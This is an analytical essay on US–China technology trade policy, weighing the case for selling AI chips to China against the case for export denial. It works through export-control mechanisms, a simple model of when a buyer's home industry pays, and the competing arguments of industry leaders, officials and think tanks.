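# Whether selling technology to rivals keeps them dependent or denial breeds self-reliance

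## The dispute and the buyer's decision behind it

A country that leads in a technology can sell it to a rival or withhold it, a policy called denial. A government that sells hopes the rival will keep buying, or at most copy, and never build a competing industry, while one that withholds hopes the rival will fall behind without the technology. Supporters of each policy say the other helps the rival catch up. Their dispute is largely a factual one about how buyers respond when a rival offers them a technology and when it refuses.

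The most actively debated case today is the AI chip, a processor built for training and running AI models. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia, the leading American designer of these chips, ship its H20 chip to China. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) covered the debate that followed. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that when the Chinese do not buy American chips, "they're innovating and making their own chips", and could end up ahead. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, replied that unrestricted sales would amount to "handing them the tools to beat us economically and militarily". Senator Todd Young, a Republican, thought both arguments made sense.

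Hassett and Krishnamoorthi can both be right, because they mean different things by catching up. Hassett is talking about who will make chips, while Krishnamoorthi is talking about what China can do with the chips it has. A single shipment can both take business from Chinese chipmakers and speed up the work of Chinese AI developers.

The argument is also much older than AI. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on sales to communist states through a committee called CoCom, and they disagreed from the start about how strict the controls should be. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1996 American report that made much the same argument about encryption as Hassett makes about chips, warning that controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition".

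### Buying, copying, lock-in and inability

Much of the confusion comes from calling a country "dependent" whenever it buys foreign technology. From here on, dependence means a buyer's need for a foreign product that it could replace only slowly or at high cost. Sales figures alone do not measure this, because they include purchases that reflect only a preference. A country may, for example, buy a foreign chip because it is cheaper or faster this year, even though it could switch to a home-made one next month at little cost.

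Copying differs from buying because it is a way of learning to build. Engineers who take a foreign machine apart, or make it under licence, still need the foreigner's next design, and in that respect they stay a step behind. But their factories gain practice with every unit. Someone who wants the rival to "buy or copy instead of inventing" is therefore hoping for two things that may have opposite effects on the rival's dependence.

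Lock-in is the part of dependence that comes from the time and money it takes to switch software, skills and equipment. The standard example is CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform on which much AI software was built. A laboratory with years of CUDA code has to rewrite programs and retrain staff before it can use another company's chip, even if that chip is just as fast. Lock-in exists whether or not anyone in the buyer's country can make a good chip.

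Finally, a country may be unable to build the technology because it lacks machines, materials or experienced people. Its programmers might want to switch but have nothing to switch to. The opposite condition is self-reliance, the ability to make a technology, or an adequate substitute, without the rival's supplies. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the purpose, so a worse chip made in larger numbers may be good enough for some uses but not others.

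These conditions don't always occur together. A self-reliant country can keep importing because imports are better value, and a country that is unable to build can buy nothing because nobody will sell to it. Denial stops the buying and, over time, reduces the lock-in, since users who lose access to Nvidia's chips have to rewrite their code anyway. Whether denial also makes the rival able to build its own technology depends on what else the rival can obtain.

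### What a seller can withhold

"Technology" covers several quite different goods here, and they differ most in what the buyer keeps after the seller changes its mind.

A buyer can keep using a finished chip for years after the last shipment, but a provider can cut off rented compute (processing capacity for AI work) at once. A Chinese company can rent American chips that never enter China by paying a data centre elsewhere for access over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes one such provider, the Singapore company Megaspeed, which serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia.

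Chipmaking tools, such as the lithography machines that print circuits, let the buyer make chips for years after the sale. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred imported machines of an older type, which print with deep ultraviolet light, can almost certainly produce millions of high-end chip dies in 2026 for Huawei, China's main AI chip company, to package into AI chips. They want to restrict repairs and servicing as well as new sales. That proposal makes sense only because these machines still need outside help after delivery, which gives the seller some control over them.

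Know-how is the hardest to take back because it travels in design files, joint ventures, training courses and what people remember. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists research, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the parts of the chip supply chain that the United States had left open.

The developer of a closed AI model can offer it over the internet and withdraw it from any customer. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and no government can recall them once they are released. The US government added a category for the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export rules in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the category in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule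 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers most of the rules relevant here. It can require a licence based on the product, destination, use or buyer, and it often combines these criteria.

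Controls on products need a technical threshold, and sellers design products that stay under it. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS rewrote the thresholds the next year to cover those chips too, and Nvidia followed with the H20, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

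How strict a licence requirement is also depends on how officials review applications. They start from refusal under a "presumption of denial" but may well approve a sale under "case-by-case" review. In January 2026 BIS moved a narrow class of AI chips bound for China from the stricter policy to the looser one, as Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. Exporters needed a licence both before and after the change. Licensing decisions don't capture the full effect of export rules. Liu and colleagues report that many exporters avoided any sale that looked risky when an earlier American rule, from 2007, made them liable if they knew or should have known that a product would serve the Chinese military.

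The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It relaxed the limits in 2025, first for the H20 and then, in a December announcement, for the more powerful H200. In November 2026 it tightened them again with a rule on rented compute, which BIS (2026) presented as closing a way around the limits on chip exports.

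Controls on particular buyers work mainly through the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes, and the grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), a listing creates a licence requirement for whatever items the entry names, usually with a presumption of denial, but does not outlaw all business with the firm. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa's *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) counts more than 1,300 Chinese firms added since 2013 and estimates that listing cuts a firm's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, but does not on average drive it out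 of business.

An obvious weakness of the list is that it covers only the companies it names, not their legally separate subsidiaries or sister companies. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 by extending the rules to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, but then suspended the change, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

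The foreign-direct product rule lets Washington stop a sale in which no American company takes part. A good made abroad falls under American law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The rule also sets a condition about where the good is going or who is involved. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022) gives an example in which an American company designs a chip in the United States, and contractors abroad manufacture and assemble it on American equipment. If a specially marked firm on the Entity List is a party to the deal, the rule covers the chip both because of its design and because of the equipment used to make it.

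BIS expanded this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories. The version for advanced computing chips applies even if the buyer is not listed. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it covers shipments to China and shipments anywhere in the world to a company headquartered there. In December 2024 BIS added versions aimed at the production of advanced chips, which covered chipmaking tools made abroad. These rules work only as long as American technology is hard to avoid, because a factory that did without it would fall outside them.

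### When building pays

All of these rules affect a rival that makes its own decisions. The model below uses invented numbers only to illustrate what the rival's decision depends on.

Suppose a government imports a technology and is considering a home industry that would cost more than importing. Let q be the chance, in any year, that the seller cuts off supply. Let L be the loss if that happens, s the share of the loss that a home industry would prevent, and F the yearly cost of keeping that industry going. The industry works like an insurance policy, and it is worth having when

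q × s × L > F.

If L = 200, s = 0.6 and F = 20, in any unit of money, the industry would save 120 in a cut-off, so building it pays once q, the yearly risk of a cut-off, exceeds 20/120, or one in six. At a risk of 10%, the expected saving is 12, which is less than F, so the government should keep importing. At 25%, the saving rises to 30 and the government should build.

If the seller cuts off supply, the risk becomes a certainty and building pays whenever s is above one in ten, so only a country that could replace almost nothing should give up. This is the main argument against denial. It also explains why people who favour denial care so much about chipmaking tools, since a rival without them has a low s and a high F.

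Resuming sales does not fully undo the effects of an embargo. The buyer acts on its own estimate of q, and a government that has lived through one embargo will not return to its old estimate just because shipments have resumed. If the ban left it expecting a 30% yearly risk and friendlier relations lower that to 20%, the risk is still above one in six, so it will buy the chips and keep building its own. Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, offers a possible Soviet example. In the 1970s Soviet planners seem to have tried to reduce their reliance on Western technology but not their grain imports. Smith suggests that they may have thought themselves more exposed to American pressure in technology; if so, they were assessing the risk separately for each product.

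The loss L is hard to estimate. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models it in more detail. For each product, a government estimates what fraction of its normal imports would still arrive from each supplier in a crisis, and how much of its normal exports it could redirect to home use at short notice. It then weights the resulting shortage by how much political trouble it would cause. In this model, a second foreign supplier lowers L even if the home industry makes none of the product.

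Successful selling can therefore give the buyer more reason to become self-reliant. Suppose imports spread through the economy until the loss from a cut-off, L, rises from 200 to 300. With the other numbers unchanged, building becomes worthwhile at a risk of one in nine instead of one in six. But imports also take customers from home producers, whose losses the government has to cover. If that raises F from 20 to 30 while L stays at 200, the threshold rises to one in four. With both changes, it returns to one in six. This reasoning doesn't establish which effect is larger.

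The closest published model to this sketch is in Arad and Hillman's *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, from the late 1970s. They had in mind Israel's choice between building its own warplanes and relying on future imports. In their model, a government can import safely now but fears an embargo later. Producing at home today costs more than importing, but the experience lowers future production costs. The best policy raises home output until the income lost on the last unit equals the benefit of cheaper production under embargo, multiplied by the probability of embargo. The country produces nothing at home until the threat is large enough, after which any further rise in the threat raises output.

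Two of their other results bear on the chip dispute. First, the price the buyer expects to pay in future if trade stays open has no effect on how much home industry it builds now. The buyer builds that industry in case trade stops, so a seller's promise of low prices changes nothing unless it also makes an embargo look less likely. Second, private firms left to themselves ignore the threat of an embargo, because preparing for one would mean a certain loss today and, at best, no profit later. Chinese companies may therefore prefer American chips even while their government pays for domestic ones.

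Arad and Hillman also assume that practice never makes the home producer cheaper than the foreigner, so the country goes back to importing if no embargo comes. That may be true of a small country's fighter planes, but it is doubtful for China, where a protected industry might end up competing abroad. If it did, the true F would be lower than it first appears, and the case for building at home would be stronger.

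### Learning by doing

The inequality treats building as a yes-or-no choice, but how fast the buyer builds matters as much to the seller. Practice affects that speed, because in many industries unit costs fall as total past output grows, often described as a fixed percentage drop for each doubling. A home producer that has made 400,000 chips is one doubling behind a producer that has made 800,000. If each doubling cuts unit cost by 20%, the more experienced firm's unit cost is 0.8 times the home producer's, so the home producer's is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as high, or 25% higher.

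Suppose the rival's market buys 400,000 chips a year. If the home producer makes all of them, it reaches 800,000 in total after two years. If imports take half the sales, it has made only 400,000 by then, its chips cost 25% more than they would have, and it needs another two years to reach 800,000. In this example, foreign sales slow the industry without stopping it, even if the government had decided to build it either way. This is a more defensible argument for selling than the claim that a rival with access to good imports will not bother to build.

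The size of the effect depends on the learning rate. At 10% per doubling, the cost gap would be about 11%. More important, the effect occurs only if imports replace home-made chips. They won't if the government reserves the market for home producers, by telling companies what to buy or by keeping foreign products out. The home firm then sells 400,000 chips a year whatever Nvidia offers. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese policy in roughly these terms, with foreign firms losing access to the market as Chinese firms become more capable. Imports also won't replace home-made chips if home factories already sell every chip they can make. If Krishnamoorthi is right that China still cannot produce such chips at scale, an imported H20 adds to China's compute without reducing the practice Huawei gets.

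So the case for selling holds only if the buyer lowers its estimate of q when the seller behaves reliably, and if imports displace home production. Advocates of denial think q passed the threshold long ago. China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip rules. These advocates also expect s to stay low while the buyer cannot get the right tools. They give great weight to what the rival does with imported chips during the years when it could not have made its own, which the inequality leaves out.

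## The case for selling

Supporters of selling have made opposite assumptions about whether the buyer needs the technology. William Norris, who wanted to sell computers to Moscow in the 1970s, thought that the Soviet Union could manage without them and that refusing would only lose a sale. The officials who reopened AI chip sales to China in 2025 assumed that Chinese developers still relied on American products and that more sales would keep them reliant.

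### Computers for Moscow

Norris was chairman of Control Data, an American maker of powerful scientific computers. In December 1973 a witness told a House subcommittee that a single Control Data machine had advanced Soviet computing by fifteen years. Norris replied in a letter that his company offered only standard commercial models and that European and Japanese firms would compete with similar technology for the same business. He said he knew of no Soviet military project that had failed for lack of a computer, and he expected the United States to profit from Soviet work in mathematics and physics. Sutton reprints the letter in *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy* as part of a fierce attack on trade with the Soviet Union. In 1978, replying to people who had sent him protest cards, Norris added that the American economy needed the jobs and that withholding technology "hasn't been effective where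 it has been tried".

Norris did not argue in these letters that sales would keep the Soviet Union dependent. His company, Control Data, had been ready to sell Moscow the means to do without imports. In October 1973 it signed a letter of intent with a Soviet state committee that proposed Soviet factories that would make about 5,000 disk drives and 3,000 printers a year. Control Data would help until the Soviet side had mastered production. Norris wrote in 1978 that the company had transferred no computer technology, so the letter of intent is evidence only of what Control Data was willing to sell.

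The Nixon administration was more cautious than Norris about production. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) continued to restrict the means of designing and making computers, with some exceptions for peripheral equipment. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, valued trade mainly for its political uses. In March 1974 he warned senators that détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, might collapse if they made trade benefits depend on Jewish emigration, according to JTA's *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (1974). Congress imposed the condition anyway. JTA reported that Kissinger later complained that it had "deprived us of economic levers" and that other industrial countries had stepped in with credit and technology. Kissinger's argument is the closest of the détente arguments to the modern one, because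 he wanted the Soviet Union to have something to lose.

### Chips for China

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the modern version of this argument on CNBC in July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. He said China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States should stay a step ahead of whatever China could build. It would offer only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, but sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", as Quartz quoted him. The stack is the chips and the software people write for them.

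Under Lutnick's rule, Chinese progress ends up setting the limit on American chip exports. Few buyers would want a chip worse than Huawei's, but a far better one would give China more computing power than was needed to win the sale. Washington therefore has to approve a better chip each time Huawei improves, and American officials have to judge Huawei's next chip correctly.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the sales the same day. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip", meaning an outdated one, and said America should withhold its best chips but compete with Huawei for market share (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

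Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, argued the case at greatest length. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits his personal lobbying with persuading President Trump to drop the H20 ban, on the ground that America was better off with a China that depended on American-designed chips than with one that had none. Huang made his fullest argument in an April 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on nearly every point. Because Huang and Nvidia stood to gain from the sales, his claims about Chinese supply and demand need support from someone outside the company.

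These men and their allies make four main claims, each with different evidence: that developers trained on CUDA will stay with it, that sales deprive Huawei of revenue and practice, that sales fund American research, and that continued supply preserves leverage.

### Developers who stay with CUDA

Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent electric cars and phones in China, yet Chinese companies came to dominate both markets. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He said drivers can change brands overnight, but programmers who leave a computing platform must redo an enormous amount of work, and most don't want to. He cited the staying power of x86 and ARM, the two families of processor design that most of the world's software is written for. He also said half of the world's AI developers are in China.

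Patel answered that Anthropic, the American AI company, runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang conceded that this was possible but said it took a lot of work. Both can be right, because large users can recover the cost of switching more easily than small ones. In an invented example, moving a company's software to Huawei's chips costs $50 million once, and the new chips save 10% of its hardware bill. A company with a $1 billion bill saves $100 million and switches, while one with a $100 million bill saves $10 million and stays. Lock-in is therefore weakest among large users, the customers Huawei most needs.

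The break-even bill in this example is $500 million, but it drops to about $143 million if the saving is 35%. Some supporters of selling cite savings of about that size. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that analysts expected Huawei's next chips to match Nvidia's H100 at 60–70% of the cost. ITIF offers this as proof that the controls have failed, but a discount that large would also pull Chinese customers away from CUDA under open trade. Patel rated Huawei's hardware much lower, putting its 910C at a third to a half of the H200 on measures such as processing speed and memory. On his figures, Chinese companies would keep buying from Nvidia because its chips are better, rather than because of lock-in.

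Lock-in can do what Lutnick wanted only if leaving CUDA is more trouble than it is worth for the largest Chinese companies, the Chinese government lets them choose, and they have not already done the work of leaving. Huang said in 2026 that the controls had already forced China's AI developers to concentrate on domestic designs, though he thought this could still be reversed.

Huang also worried about buyers in other countries. He said China is the largest contributor of open-weight models, and that people in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will use them. If Chinese laboratories tune those models for Huawei's chips, he argued, they will run best on Huawei hardware "out of the box", and buyers elsewhere will order it. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, released a new model on Huawei first.

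This argument needs more than Chinese success with open models. Retuning a model for Nvidia's chips would have to be hard, which Patel doubted because Nvidia has the engineers and full access to the model. Huawei would also need chips to spare for export, and a well-tuned model would have to run better on them than on a much newer Nvidia chip. Huang answered that design matters more than the fineness of the circuits. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 50 times better than the previous generation, while their transistors improved by only about 75%. This suggests that Huawei could go far with older factories, but also that Nvidia's lead rests largely on design skill, which it would not lose at once if it lost the Chinese market.

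### Taking sales from Huawei

Sacks argues that every chip Nvidia sells in China is one that Huawei does not. Huawei loses both the revenue and the practice that would lower its costs. Huang pointed out that when Nvidia was shut out, Huawei had a record year and several Chinese chip companies sold shares to the public. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

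The zero is weaker evidence against American controls than it looks, because Washington had reopened H20 sales three months earlier and by October Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy. Huawei's good year shows only that it sold a lot while Nvidia was absent. It might have sold nearly as much with Nvidia present if Chinese customers wanted more chips than the two companies together could supply.

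Patel noticed an apparent contradiction in Huang's argument. Huang said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better, but also that they gave China nothing it could not get from Huawei. Huang saw no conflict: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." His answer works if Huawei has spare capacity, because Chinese companies would then buy Nvidia's chips when they were available and otherwise use larger numbers of Huawei's.

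Whether Huawei has that capacity determines the drawbacks of selling as well as the benefits. Suppose China imports chips with 100 units of computing power. If 80 of those units replace chips Huawei would otherwise have sold, China's total computing power rises by only 20, which is close to what Sacks and Huang describe. If only 10 units replace Huawei's chips, China gains 90, and the sale does little harm to Huawei while helping Chinese AI developers a great deal, as opponents fear.

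The case for selling is strongest when Chinese factories can already fill most of the demand, and it weakens the further they fall short. In the interview, Huang said China had plenty of chips, plenty of memory and almost free electricity, and that Huawei had shipped "millions". Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of America's computing power, and noted that the heads of Chinese AI companies complained of a shortage. Those complaints count against Huang, since companies with a ready substitute would have little reason to make them. His main evidence was China's large output of mainstream chips, but most of that capacity cannot make AI processors.

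Even where imports displace Huawei, the Chinese government can replace some of the company's lost revenue with subsidies. ITIF counts three national chip funds, of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The practice Huawei loses by selling fewer chips is harder to replace, unless the state also orders companies to buy its chips.

### Paying for the leader's research

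ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so a company that loses foreign customers will eventually lose its lead. It puts Nvidia's loss from the 2025 restriction on the H20 at $5.5 billion. The argument needs separate evidence that controls cost American suppliers money and that those suppliers would have spent the lost money on research they now cannot afford.

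The best evidence on the first part comes from Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper revised in 2025. They collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had placed on the Entity List or two related lists. They matched the names to a database of suppliers and customers to find which American companies had been selling to a Chinese firm when BIS listed it, then compared those suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry at the same time.

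The affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. Revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks tightened their lending. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to firms on a list. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

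Meanwhile, the listed Chinese firms took on new Chinese suppliers, and revenue rose at non-American companies that already sold to them. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, whose sales to listed firms grew until the Dutch government restricted them several years later. Norris had predicted in 1973 that when an American company withdrew, a foreign competitor would take the order.

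The $130 billion measures the profits that investors expected suppliers to lose, estimated at the time of each listing, not a fall in research spending. Capital expenditure did not drop significantly. Crosignani and colleagues take this as a sign that the controls left long-term investment opportunities largely intact and led firms to make short-term cuts, for instance in staff. Their data end around the time the AI chip rules began and cover bans on particular buyers, not on a whole class of chips.

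ITIF's argument doesn't fit Nvidia well. The company's revenue rose from about $27 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later, with the AI chip controls in force throughout. It might have grown faster without them, but it could still pay for its next generation of chips without unrestricted access to China. Huang told Patel that Nvidia even invests in American AI laboratories that cannot afford its products. Patel also said that demand for advanced chips was outrunning the capacity to make them. If he is right, other customers will buy many of the chips that China doesn't.

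The research argument is stronger for companies that don't have other customers waiting to buy, such as some of the suppliers Crosignani and colleagues studied. It is also stronger against controls that reach beyond China, because a company loses far more when it is shut out of much of the world than when it loses a single market. ITIF was writing partly about one such control, a January 2025 rule that would have capped chip sales to 120 countries.

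### Keeping leverage

In RealClearMarkets' *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient*, Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a professor of international affairs, argues that the best hold over China may be a "leash" rather than a ban. While Chinese firms need American chips and software, Washington can influence Beijing's conduct by granting or refusing licences. It loses that leverage once China has its own chips and software. Sheehan compares this leverage with the power the United States draws from the dollar, which makes up about 58% of disclosed foreign reserves.

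The comparison with the dollar overstates the leverage that chips provide. A country can replace Nvidia by supplying its own data centres, without having to persuade its trading partners to switch as it would if it gave up the dollar. Leverage from chips lasts only as long as China would need to replace them, and stockpiles let China hold out longer. That leverage also fails if other suppliers step in, as they did with Kissinger's levers. And Washington can only win concessions that Beijing would rather make than go without chips.

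Leverage also conflicts with the rest of the case for selling. Beijing will yield to a threat only if it thinks a cut-off is likely, in which case it will not slow its own chip programme. A seller can reconcile the two aims by setting narrow, predictable conditions, so that the buyer knows how to keep supplies coming. The United States has done little of this. It allowed sales of the H20 chip, stopped them and allowed them again within a few months, and its commerce secretary then said on television that the purpose was addiction. The word recalls the opium that Britain forced China to admit in the nineteenth century. According to Phenomenal World, Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the chip.

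## The case for denial

Opponents of chip sales doubt that the Chinese government would let its companies grow dependent on American chips. If they are right, selling gives China compute and earns the United States little beyond revenue. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, said at Davos that the H200 sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His company competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back, so he has a commercial interest in restricting sales, as Jensen Huang had in allowing them.

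Supporters of denial believe that Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, and that chips keep working after the seller withdraws. They think China is so short of compute that each imported chip immediately adds to its AI capability. They also think delaying China is worthwhile even if it eventually catches up, which is the hardest of these claims to judge.

### Building and buying at once

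Sam Bresnick (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, explains in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* why sales might not produce dependence. He thinks China is building up its own chip industry while using American chips to avoid falling behind. The state subsidises Chinese chipmakers and presses companies to use Chinese products wherever these will do. Companies otherwise use the best American chips they can get. Officials have told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools domestically. They have reportedly told AI laboratories to run finished models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to let them have Nvidia's H200 for advanced research.

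Selling chips to China does little to slow Chinese chipmakers under these rules, which reserve half the market for them however good Nvidia's chips are. Bresnick also does not expect steadier supplies to make Beijing relax. Beijing knows that Washington could cut off supplies again, he writes, and "a temporary pause does not change that expectation".

Craig Singleton (2025) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, *China Won’t Get Addicted to America’s Chips*, that "Beijing will take what it needs today to reach self-reliance tomorrow." He noted that Chinese companies had stockpiled A800 and H800 chips before Washington blocked their sale to China in 2023. In *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Smith and Burack (2025) expect Chinese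 companies to discard Nvidia once Huawei can replace it.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that American chips would give China "breathing room" to fix its weaknesses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes one way this could happen. If American chips serve the Chinese market, China can send its own older chips to data centres abroad. Huang feared instead that a ban would spread Huawei's chips around the world. Anthropic's version is more plausible while chips are short in China, because Huawei would have few to export under a ban.

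None of this shows how fast China will become self-reliant. Beijing was committed to self-reliance before the AI chip controls, but an embargo could still lead it to reach that goal sooner.

### Generators and power companies

In September 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, compared AI chips to generators in a Just Security article, *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. A power company can raise its price or cut off a customer at any time, but a generator's maker has no such control once the machine is running, and the owner can add another make or replace the machine later. Similarly, a Chinese developer can run any code on Nvidia's chips and gradually move its software to Chinese ones.

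Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They included H800s that had probably reached China before Washington banned them in October 2023. DeepSeek used H800s to train its V3 model at the end of 2024, more than a year after the ban.

But chips go out of date much faster than generators. If American laboratories double their compute every year, a Chinese laboratory that matches them today and then buys nothing will have an eighth of their compute after three years, even if all its chips still work. So a cut-off hurts a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier, but slowly, which gives the buyer time to find other chips.

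The CNAS researchers would prefer American companies to rent compute to Chinese companies, or to sell them AI models and applications, because the provider can withdraw these. Renting preserves more leverage than selling chips, though a laboratory that trains a model on rented chips may keep the model when the contract ends. Renting also helps Chinese developers immediately, which is why many supporters of denial wanted the restrictions that Washington placed on it in November 2026.

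### The American laboratories that left Nvidia

Huang's argument for selling depends heavily on lock-in. The CNAS researchers replied that two of America's leading AI developers had already overcome it. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips, but by September 2025 it had moved most of its computing to other companies' chips. It was optimising its training for Amazon's Trainium chips and also using Google's TPUs and some Nvidia chips. Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs. The researchers called Nvidia's chips "less of an addiction than a gateway drug". They reasoned that if American companies could leave Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese companies under government orders probably could too.

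This is good evidence that large developers can escape lock-in, but it is little help in judging whether China can make the chips they would need. Anthropic and Google had alternatives because Google and Amazon design capable chips and can order them from the world's most advanced factories. Most American-designed AI chips are made in Taiwan, according to Chhabra. American rules bar Huawei from using those factories, and export restrictions prevent China from buying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that would help it build its own. A Chinese laboratory could therefore rewrite all its software and still not find enough good chips to run it on.

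Smith and Burack cite reports that DeepSeek delayed a model because of "persistent technical issues" in training on Chinese chips. According to the reports, the causes were unstable chips, slow links between chips and poor software, and only the software problem has much to do with lock-in. Still, Bresnick notes that Zhipu, a Chinese start-up, has since released a model that it trained on domestic chips.

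Partial controls may even have deepened DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia for a while. To cope with the slow links between H800 chips, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and they wrote that code at a lower level than CUDA. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, presents this as an example of Chinese ingenuity under restrictions. The work was ingenious, but code written so closely around Nvidia's hardware is also harder to move to another company's.

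The CNAS researchers were therefore probably too optimistic about how soon Chinese laboratories could follow Anthropic and Google, but their conclusion about selling still holds. If Chinese laboratories stay with Nvidia mainly because Huawei cannot supply enough good chips, they will have a reason to switch once it can, no matter how many Nvidia chips they have bought by then.

### What an extra chip adds

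Amodei argues that a laboratory with more chips can go further with a discovery that makes training more efficient. This is his answer to people who think scarcity will simply make Chinese developers more inventive. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A discovery that halves the compute needed cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million. Anthropic adds that finding such methods takes many experiments, which also use a lot of compute.

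Chips also limit how many people and programs can use a model after training. A country short of chips might train a model as good as a foreign one and still be unable to run it widely enough to get much economic or military benefit.

Several Chinese executives say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. These remarks are not neutral, because Chinese companies have an interest in getting more chips.

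Smith and Burack add that Nvidia's chips were sold out, so any made for China would leave fewer for American and allied customers. That loss probably matters less than China's gain. Suppose the United States has 700 units of compute and China has 100. If China receives 20 more units from extra production, the American lead falls from 7 times to about 5.8 times. If those 20 units come out of American orders instead, it falls to about 5.7 times.

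The military benefits of denial vary by application. Bresnick reports that DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in the Chinese military's procurement documents. He thinks tighter controls would hold back large language models and systems that help commanders make decisions. But he concedes that several military uses, particularly computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips.

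### A guaranteed home market

Opponents of denial reply that denial gives Huawei customers it would otherwise struggle to win. Many Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips. While they can buy them, Huawei has to offer something better or cheaper, or the Chinese government has to force reluctant companies to switch. An American ban makes them switch without Beijing having to force them, so companies that would have avoided Huawei's chips now have to buy them, report their faults and write software for them. Arad and Hillman's model supports this argument, since private firms in it do not prepare for an embargo on their own. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom ICLE quotes, says the controls plant "the seeds for competition" in an industry the United States dominates.

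Bresnick thinks that strict controls would now do little to advance China's self-sufficiency. Beijing already reserves part of the market for Chinese producers, and they cannot make enough high-quality chips to meet demand.

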